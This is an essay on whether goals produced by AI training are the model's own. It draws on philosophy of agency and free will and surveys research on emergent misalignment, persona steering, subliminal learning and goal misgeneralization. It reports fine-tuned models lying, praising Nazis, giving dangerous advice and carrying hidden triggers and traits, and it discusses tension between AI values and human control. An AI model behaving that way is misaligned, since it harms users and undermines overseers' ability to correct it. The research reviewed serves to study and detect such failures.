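The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The heat is the *triggering cause*, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat controls a garage door and not a furnace. The *structuring cause* is whatever led to that arrangement. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or wired it that way as a joke. In Dretske's later paper, *Psychological vs. biological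 explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Dretske thinks that when we cite someone's reasons, we are giving a structuring cause, which explains why an internal state leads to one movement and not another. In an ordinary thermostat, the metal strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew that its shape indicates the temperature and wired it accordingly, so the reasons are the engineer's.

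Suppose a rat is in a cage with a lever that delivers food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already occurs whenever the light is on, but at first it doesn't make the rat press the lever. After enough rewarded presses, it does. The state gained this control because it indicates the light, and nobody had to find it or connect it to anything. Dretske holds that the state has become a simple belief of the rat's own.

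Training by curated reward is more like the rat's case than the thermostat's. OpenAI's staff did not connect InstructGPT's internal states to its answers by hand, and they would not have known which states to connect. They chose what to reward, but so did the experimenter who set up the cage, and Dretske doesn't attribute the rat's reasons to the experimenter. Yet Dretske resisted extending this to machines, writing in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin (2022) points this out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* and finds it surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks.

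A better reason to hesitate is that the rat wanted food before the experimenter arrived. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske identifies a desire for something with the tendency to form these links when they lead to that thing. The rat keeps that tendency after it leaves the cage. With a language model, the training program forms the links and stops when the developer freezes the weights. On Dretske's theory, one could therefore say that a frozen model has beliefs of its own but that the desire behind them belonged to the training process.

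### Learning to act for later results

Butlin agrees with Dretske that agency requires learning, but thinks the learning must be of a particular kind. His counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. As it learned from labeled pictures, a pattern of activity came to control the answer "panda" because that pattern indicates pandas. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Each picture came with the correct answer, and AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next.

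In reinforcement learning, an action usually affects the next situation, and the reward may come several steps later. To do well, a system has to learn to take actions that are valuable only because of what they lead to. Butlin argues that a system has goals, and is an agent, if it learned to act as it does through a process that is sensitive to this *instrumental value*.

One such process is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and after each step it changes the estimate to reduce the error

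$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an assistant can either praise a business plan, which earns 1 point and ends the conversation, or ask about the rent, which earns nothing but lets it give advice worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. The first time the assistant asks and then advises, the estimate for advising rises to 5, while the estimate for asking stays at zero. The second time, asking has an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so its estimate rises to 2.25, which is already more than praise can earn. With more practice, the estimate for asking approaches 9.

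The assistant now asks about the rent because of what the question leads to, although nobody rewarded the question itself. Any algorithm meets Butlin's requirement if the total reward at the end influences which earlier steps the system learns to take.

He also thinks a frozen system is still an agent, because the process that led it to produce its outputs makes them actions. Kenton and colleagues look for adaptation to new consequences, so they generally conclude that a frozen system is not an agent.

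Butlin denies that base models are agents, since the words they predict in training don't affect the text they see next. He says the same of a system that learns by imitation to copy a reinforcement learning agent's every move. The original agent made those moves because of their instrumental value, but the copy's training was not sensitive to that value. This matters for flattery because Yang and colleagues found that most of it was already present in open models by the end of imitation training, which often used examples written by other models. On Butlin's account, a habit of flattery learned this way is the model's disposition but not its goal, even if the model that wrote the examples aimed to please.

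Later training can add goals, but which ones depends on how many steps each reward covers. InstructGPT received one score for each answer, and the next prompt was unrelated. It could learn to choose its first words based on the answer they led to, but not to choose an answer based on what the user would do next. Training on tasks with many steps removes that limit.

### Borrowed norms

Even if training produces goals, they might not be the system's own. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that when an engineer supplies the reward function, the agent's standards of success are "borrowed, not generated". Rewarding the agent for curiosity doesn't help, because a person designed that objective too. Saying that evolution gave animals their rewards isn't enough either, since evolution requires living things that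 already maintain and copy themselves.

Like Barandiaran and Almendros, Hamidi and Deacon trace standards of success to self-maintenance. Their simplest example is a hypothetical virus-like particle in which one chemical process produces catalysts, another builds a container around them, and each keeps the other going.

This is a plausible account of how there could be success and failure without a designer, but it is less plausible as a test of whose goal something is. A woman on hunger strike pursues a goal that threatens her survival, and the goal is still hers. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that she has goals only because she is a living thing, since they present self-maintenance as a necessary basis for human agency and not a full theory of it. But then their objection applies to every machine that doesn't maintain itself, including one that nobody designed, so it isn't an objection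 to curation in particular.

### Manipulation arguments

Philosophers of free will have argued more directly that an agent's choices can be someone else's doing. Their arguments are about moral responsibility, but they are relevant here because they involve agents who seem normal in every way except that others arranged their values.

Derk Pereboom's argument has four cases, in all of which Professor Plum kills Ms. White for personal gain. Each time, Plum thinks about what to do, endorses the desire he acts on, and could have responded to reasons against it. The cases differ in what made him choose as he did:

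1. Neuroscientists use a device to make his reasoning more selfish just before he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where past events and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

The argument then runs as follows:

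- **First premise:** Plum is not responsible in case 1.
- **Second premise:** no difference between one case and the next affects whether he is responsible.
- **Conclusion:** Plum is not responsible in case 4, and nor is anyone else in a world like that.

Alfred Mele's *zygote argument* involves only one designer, the goddess Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because her world is deterministic, she can work out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about after careful, rational thought. She makes the zygote and never interferes again.

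- **First premise:** because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is neither free nor responsible.
- **Second premise:** in a deterministic world, no significant difference separates his origin from anyone else's.
- **Conclusion:** in a deterministic world, nobody is free or responsible.

Mele sets out this argument without endorsing its conclusion. Some philosophers reject the first premise of such arguments and say that the manipulated person is responsible. Others look for a difference that the second premise leaves out.

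Training a model is most like cases 2 and 3, while secretly changing a running assistant's instructions, as a developer might, is closer to case 1. If both arguments succeed, they count against ordinary people in a deterministic world as much as against Plum and Ernie, so they give no reason to say that a person's goals are her own while a model's belong to its trainers. Separating the two would require a difference between training and ordinary life, and the second premise of each argument denies that there is one.

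In the lecture *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada reaches a similar conclusion without assuming determinism. An agent whose reward function favors cheese over grapes can't knowingly and competently choose grapes. It also can't learn a different reward function, because the reward function is the standard it learns by. Sripada concludes that no such agent is truly responsible for what it does. This includes people if human minds work the same way, which he calls an open empirical question. His argument fits a frozen language model less well, because a trained system may not adopt its reward function as its goal, as Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*.

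### Present structure or history

Harry Frankfurt held that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it fits with their other desires now, not on how they came to have it. Suppose one addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, while another wants his craving to be the desire he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict's attitude a *second-order volition* in favor of his craving, and it makes the craving his own in a way that the first addict's is not. By this standard, the selfish desire is Plum's own in all four cases, as long as he endorses it.

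An assistant can write that it would rather be honest than pleasing, but training may have taught it to write this without changing how it behaves. A better test would be to let it edit the notes that guide its later conversations and see whether it removes anything that encourages flattery. In 2025, Ward knew of no work that evaluated whether AI systems can reflect on their goals and change them as a result.

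Mele objects to Frankfurt's approach with another story. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she has come to value the work over the years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things. Their dean hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's competing values overnight and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work and, on reflection, fully approves of her new values. Her values now have the same structure as Ann's, but it is hard to believe they are hers in the same way. Mele argues that this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her own values, and left her with values she can't give up.

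John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also think that history matters, but they specify what must have happened rather than what must not have happened. On their view, people are responsible for what they do when they act from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. They make it their own by coming to see themselves, based on suitable evidence, as a source of effects in the world and as fair targets of praise and blame. Children usually learn to see themselves this way because their parents treat them this way, so on this theory other people's influence can help make someone's way of deciding their own.

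### Two models with identical weights

To vary a model's past while keeping everything about its present the same, we can compare a carefully trained model with one whose identical weights came from a random process. Nobody will ever encounter the second model. If it has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of getting them all right at random is one in 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion.

| View | Carefully trained model | Accidental copy |
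|---|---|---|
| The definition of a goal used here | Has certain goals | Has the same goals |
| Frankfurt | They are its own if it endorses them | The same |
| Dretske and Butlin | They are its own where the right kind of learning produced them | Has no goals yet |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Its way of deciding is its own only if it has taken responsibility for it | Not its own yet |
| Mele | Depends on whether training bypassed an ability to assess values | Nobody bypassed anything |

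By the definition used here, both models have the same goals because their behavior is organized in the same way. The accidental copy has no trainer, so its goals can't be a trainer's. If they are the copy's own, someone who denies that the trained model's goals are its own has to explain what the trainers took away by choosing the rewards. Curation alone therefore doesn't settle who owns a goal.

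One could reject this by denying that the accidental copy has any goals. Butlin accepts the equivalent claim about people, that a perfect replica of an adult that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. Ludwig finds this kind of claim implausible, since if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their actions by citing their reasons. Butlin worries that a system's present workings may reveal too little, since an image classifier and a trained game player both seem simply to react to their inputs. This worry is less pressing for current models that reason at length before they act. In any case, Butlin's view doesn't help someone who thinks that training deprives a model of its own goals, because it gives the trained model a better claim to its goals than the accidental copy has.

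Mele's is the only view here on which careful training could count against ownership, and only if the model already had some ability to assess its values. A base model that can continue text in any character's voice has no settled values to override, so the first training it gets after that stage is more like Diana creating Ernie than like the brainwashing of Beth. Retraining a finished assistant to drop values it endorses is closer to Beth's case.

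### What Anthropic tells Claude about its values

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models, several of which are listed among the authors. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues hope that Claude's training is compatible with Claude's choices being its own, because everyone's character comes from somewhere. They hope Claude can at least have the kind of freedom that comes from acting coherently, rationally, and in ways it endorses as an expression of who it is. This is close to Frankfurt's view, because such freedom depends on how Claude's values fit together and not on who chose them.

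The constitution also gives reasons for its values. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways to use good judgment in new situations. On Mele's view, explaining the values could also affect whether they are the model's own, since explanation appeals to an ability to assess values instead of bypassing that ability. But training changes the weights whether or not the model would have found the explanation convincing.

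Claude's agreement with its values is weak evidence that they are its own, because successful training would produce such agreement either way. In tests summarized on a web page also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic showed four models the constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its first sentence every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 12 responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in four. In one response, a model said the values felt "like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing". Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training may give a model flawed values without the model being aware of it.

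In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the attempt to combine good values with acceptance of human control. He argues that an AI can't always do both what people tell it and what is right, because the two will sometimes conflict. In his reading, Claude needs a reason to listen to Anthropic at all, so the company is bargaining when it promises to explain its decisions and to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with whether this arrangement will work, but his criticism also bears on whether deference can be one of Claude's own values. It can be if Claude defers because it finds the reasons good, but if Claude defers only in exchange for something, deference is more like a term in a contract.

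### Where the comparison with upbringing fails

Everyone's character comes from somewhere, but developers have far more control over a model than parents have over a young child, and parents can't rewrite a grown child's values. Parents also raise only a few children, who meet teachers and friends with other ideas, while a developer's choices shape every copy of a model. Anthropic warns that Claude's errors can be duplicated across conversations. This makes a bad value more dangerous, but it doesn't make it less the model's own, just as each child's honesty would still be that child's own if one couple raised a million honest children.

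Training is also more direct, because a program adjusts the weights itself, while parents have to work through what a child notices and accepts, but the results of training are less precise than the method. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training no longer had this broad effect. Similarly, a child who plays a bully in a school play learns something different from a child whose parents praise real bullying.

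Some apparent goals do not come from a trainer's decision. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that its later training encouraged that goal.

Unlike parents, who can't raise the same child twice, a developer can train many versions of a model and release the one it likes best. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing some desired trait, 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing it at least once ($1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$). So the developer can get something like Diana's control over the outcome without her foresight. However, discarding the other 21 versions doesn't change the released one. The selection explains why users meet a model with this trait, but not how that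 model acquired it.

Finally, most parents want some things for their child's own sake, whereas a developer sells what it trains. A commercial motive doesn't by itself make a goal less the system's own, since a boy raised to take over the family shop can truly want to run it. But it gives the developer a reason to instill goals it would rather not disclose. The constitution tells Claude that influencing someone in ways it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out, is a warning sign of manipulation. We could apply the same test to training. Suppose a company secretly rewarded an assistant for keeping customers subscribed. If the assistant could reflect on its goals, we could test whether this one was its own by telling it about the reward and seeing whether it still endorsed the goal.

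## What experiments show about where dispositions sit

Telling an assistant about a secret reward would change what it reads and leave its weights alone. Researchers can also do the reverse, altering the weights or the activity they produce while keeping the prompts the same. Or they can change one element of the training pipeline, such as the data, and train the model again. The views about where the agent is lead to somewhat different predictions:

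| Intervention | If the tendency belongs to the model or its persona | If it belongs to the user and assistant together | If it belongs to the training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the context, keep the weights | It persists, or varies in ways the weights determine | It varies with the user | The frozen model does not adjust to new consequences |
| Change the weights, keep the context | It changes at once | It changes less where the user contributes more | If the loop aims at the tendency, later training restores it |
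| Change one element of the pipeline and retrain | The new model has a different tendency | The user's contribution stays the same | If the loop aims at an outcome, it finds another route there |

The best test of whether a loop has goals of its own would be to check the predictions about what it would restore or reach by another route. None of the experiments below does this, because in each one the researchers decided what to train on next.

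A change in behavior also doesn't show whether the thing altered was part of the system or an outside cause, because altering either can change what the system does. Mutual manipulability requires that changing a part affects the behavior and that changing the behavior affects the part, but most of these studies did not measure both effects. They can still show what a disposition depends on after training.

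### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Betley discovered the effect by accident when he was fine-tuning a model for an unrelated project and asked it about its alignment.

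How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The original researchers also repeated the training with one element changed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the broad misbehavior did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Marks and colleagues apply their persona account to these results and to a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century.

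Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it could hardly have taught the model a whole new character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

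If so, fine-tuning brought out a disposition that earlier training had made available. This moderately supports the view that the disposition is the model's, because the people who ran the original fine-tuning neither wanted the broad misbehavior nor described it to the model. The wider pipeline may still have contributed, since the representation presumably came from text that a developer's staff had selected.

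Models also respond very differently to the same training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed clear emergent misalignment in both runs. In one test, the models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

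Tests of versions saved during one training run showed that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, without a significant increase in broad misbehavior. That increase came only with further training. A model can therefore learn the narrow skill without the broad disposition, and an engineer can determine whether it acquires both by choosing when to stop training.

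Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, always on subjects outside the training data, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that went from deceiving people in 20% of its answers to 60% would score 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on one dataset of sycophantic answers raised other bad behaviors by 0.33 on average.

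This variation is further evidence that the model matters, since the same data produced different dispositions. But some of the variation may come from the method. Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, which can make answers look worse without any change in disposition. For Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers suspect that their training technique could adjust only some of the relevant parts of the network. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion weights, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

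It is also uncertain how firmly the disposition is fixed in the weights. Wang and colleagues reduced misbehavior in a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery when they alternated risky and safe financial advice in training Qwen2.5-14B. About 40 safe examples ended most of the misbehavior, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could make the recovered model misbehave again, so the apparently lasting change was at least partly an effect of answer length.

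### Directions that control a trait

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many recurring patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a direction, a list of numbers $v$ that a researcher can add to the model's activity $h$ while it runs:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

A positive $c$ strengthens the pattern and a negative $c$ weakens it. Changing a pattern's strength this way is called *steering*. Of 2.1 million patterns, the team tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that gave the greatest control over misbehavior.

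The researchers call the most powerful pattern the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misbehavior. The researchers did this without changing the prompts or retraining the models.

Beckmann and Butlin also describe *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activity that Runjin Chen and colleagues found for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Chen's team instructed a model to display a trait, then to suppress it, and compared its activity in the two cases. They used these directions to predict and control the personality changes that narrow training caused. Beckmann and Butlin add that a simple kind of fine-tuning can only add a constant vector to a model's activity. If that vector lies along a persona direction,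 the fine-tuning has the same effect as steering.

Steering is strong evidence that a disposition depends on the model's present state. If a developer can make an assistant less flattering by subtracting a direction from its activations, the raters who preferred flattery during training no longer help produce it. Someone who thinks the training loop is the agent can accept this, but would then have to say that the agent is not the thing that has the disposition to flatter.

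It is less clear whether the disposition belongs to the whole model or to a persona. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, including a librarian and a demon, and recorded each model's average activity for each character. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like the ordinary assistant's to fantastical ones such as ghosts.

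Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant persona, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In an evil persona, it is strongly active for phishing. The model's preferences therefore depend on the persona, as the model-persona view would predict, but the same part of the network represents them in both personas.

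Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. They gave fine-tuned models 822 prompts and used each model's activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each prompt was to the training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told untuned models to act evil, the pattern disappeared on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before narrow training predicts how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

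The correlation may somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer of each network. The scores also came from a language model and agreed only moderately with a human's. Their steering result is stronger evidence. Removing the misalignment direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice cut that model's misbehavior from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the medical model's misbehavior to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had strengthened one evil persona, removing either direction should have reduced the misbehavior.

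Domingues and colleagues found something similar in behavior. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. For example, one model might have become much more deceptive and the other more prejudiced. These findings weaken the case that the dispositions belong to a single misaligned persona, but not the case that they belong to the model. They could still fit a looser persona view with several partly overlapping characters.

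### The same weights in another context

Developers sometimes try to prevent emergent misalignment by diluting bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model misbehaved in less than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions. When the researchers told the same model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate with this instruction was still 22%.

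The trigger does not have to involve programming. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20% that used fish or seafood included a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to someone bored on a road trip.

To find out how much the context contributes, we also need to put a differently trained model in the same context. Dubiński and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and the educational requests for insecure code, which the original researchers had thought harmless:

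| GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on | Ordinary questions | Questions worded like the educational requests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Neither the educational wording nor training on insecure code was enough alone to produce the behavior. The wording may simply be the condition that triggers the disposition. The model trained on insecure code has the tendency even when nobody uses that wording, and the model trained on secure code lacks it. The result therefore need not mean that the disposition belongs to the model and its context together, which is the view Barack and Jaegle take of intelligence.

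Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning mostly unchanged. Depending on the tokens, the average harmfulness of a fine-tuned model's answers varied by between 52 and 74 points on a 100-point scale. Random tokens are not partners in the model's thinking, so a model's sensitivity to its context is not in itself evidence that the user and the model form a joint agent. But it does show that describing a model as misaligned is incomplete without saying under what conditions.

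For a flattering assistant, the equivalent experiment would vary the user as well as the model. Researchers would test trusting and skeptical users with a flattering assistant and with a blunt one, and measure how confident each user became in a bad plan. If only trusting users of the flattering assistant became overconfident, the overconfidence would depend on both the user and the assistant, even if the flattery depended only on the assistant. The experiments on emergent misalignment cannot test this because they used written questions with no human participants.

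Changing the context can also reveal behavior that later training failed to remove. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model then behaved almost perfectly on ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, its rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. A company that tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that its correction had worked completely.

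### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it is more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

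Someone who inspected the numbers would find nothing about animals. In a commercial pipeline, where models write much of the training data, a trait could in principle spread this way without anyone intending it. The trait would then be hard to describe as the developer's goal, even though the pipeline had caused it.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained the students with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small adapter to them:

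$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank $r$ of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have only 65,536. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. In the Qwen and Gemma models that Nief and colleagues tested, the trait usually transferred best at a middle rank. It did not transfer when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

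The trait also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after training with a wolf-loving teacher and a rank-32 adapter. Before training, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
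| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The researchers could locate the trait more precisely because an adapter can be switched on and off separately at each word. Most of the students' preference for cats or eagles remained when the adapter was active only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, and the preference almost disappeared when the adapter was active everywhere except at that word.

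This result gives a literal answer to where a disposition sits. The preference depends on a small set of added numbers and a word that activates them, and the teacher is no longer involved, which supports the view that the student bears the disposition. It is weak evidence about traits in general, because the effect disappears with a new system prompt, while a habit like flattery is robust. The paper also does not prove that all subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

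### Tracing a trait to its training data

The most direct way to measure an example's influence on a model is to train once with the example and once without it. If $B(D)$ is how often a model trained on dataset $D$ shows a behavior, the influence of example $z$ is

$$I(z) = B(D) - B(D \setminus z)$$

where $D \setminus z$ is the dataset without that example. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would cost far too much. It can also miss a cause that consists of many examples.

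Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 examples. For health advice, their tests detected misalignment at 25% but not at 5%. Removing one of the 1,500 bad answers in the 25% mixture would probably have no measurable effect, but removing most of them would eliminate the misalignment.

The toxic persona pattern inside the model had already become more active at 5%, before any test detected misbehavior. Wang and colleagues also searched for suspicious patterns using only the training examples, without questions designed to reveal misconduct. The toxic persona and three patterns related to sarcasm were still among the 100 whose activity had risen most. A developer might therefore notice that a dataset is strengthening an unwanted trait before knowing how the trait will affect behavior. Yang and colleagues used a related method in their work on flattery.

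Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced a trait in subliminal learning to particular tokens in the number lists, where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. When training ignored those tokens, the student did not acquire the trait.

The format of the data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the substance the same. Changing the format reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. An audit that checked only whether each answer was correct would have missed the effect of format.

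Results like these are the strongest evidence in these experiments that the pipeline causes the trait, because the trait changed when the researchers changed the data. They don't add support for the claim that the data are part of the agent, since deleting the number lists after training would not change the student.

### Tests of goals

To test for a goal, researchers have to change the circumstances in which a system acts. In the best-known early example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, an example of goal misgeneralization.

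The reward and the researchers' intentions both concerned the coin, so neither explains where the agent went. This is good evidence that a trained system's aim can differ from the aim of its training. The agent may have had only a complicated habit of moving right, but that habit would still have been its own. The training pipeline clearly affected the behavior, because the agents did better when the researchers varied the coin's position in some training levels.

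A language model agent usually gets its immediate goal from a prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how firmly GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, kept to such a goal. The model had to reach a marked square on a grid with walls, moving one square at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

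The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games and sometimes followed this association instead of the goal it had been given.

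The goal square came from the prompt and would be gone in the next conversation, while the attraction to keys, if the researchers are right, came from training and would appear wherever a key did. This fits the view that a virtual instance has the immediate goal and the underlying model has standing tendencies that sometimes interfere with it. The person who wrote the prompt supplied the goal but took no part in choosing the moves, so the experiment gives little support for the idea that the human and the AI form a joint agent.

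The study also looked for a map of the grid inside the model. A small network trained to read the model's activity identified about three-quarters of the squares correctly on some grids. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the map recovered this way. This suggests the model was often pursuing the goal with a faulty map. Chance explains some of the agreement, since two of the four directions often lead toward the goal on an open grid.

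Reading information from a model does not prove that the model uses it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave open models long sequences of words generated by moving around a hidden grid. The models' activity came to reflect the grid's layout, but the models did badly on simple tasks that required it. Several did much better when the prompt stated the layout outright. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* when it is readable but has no effect on the response.

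The grid-navigation researchers tried to rule this out by replacing some of GPT-OSS-20B's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's move changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in one layer, at the positions where they had read the map, did not change the move. This is much weaker evidence than the steering of GPT-4o, where adding a single direction in one layer changed the model's behavior.

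## Who should answer for a misaligned system

Suppose a user puts her savings into a second bakery because an assistant praised the idea, and the bakery fails. Even if researchers found the direction in the model's activity that produces the praise, she would not know who owes her an explanation, or whether anyone owes her money.

The word "responsible" covers several things she might want to know. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates its senses using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. For the bakery, the relevant questions are who *caused* the loss, who *deserves blame* for it, who *owes an explanation and repair*, and who *has to pay*. The answers can differ. An insurer pays for accidents it did not cause, and a new manager may have to explain and fix a fault that a predecessor left behind. Accountability, as defined here, covers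 explaining, repairing and bearing the consequences, and does not require blame.

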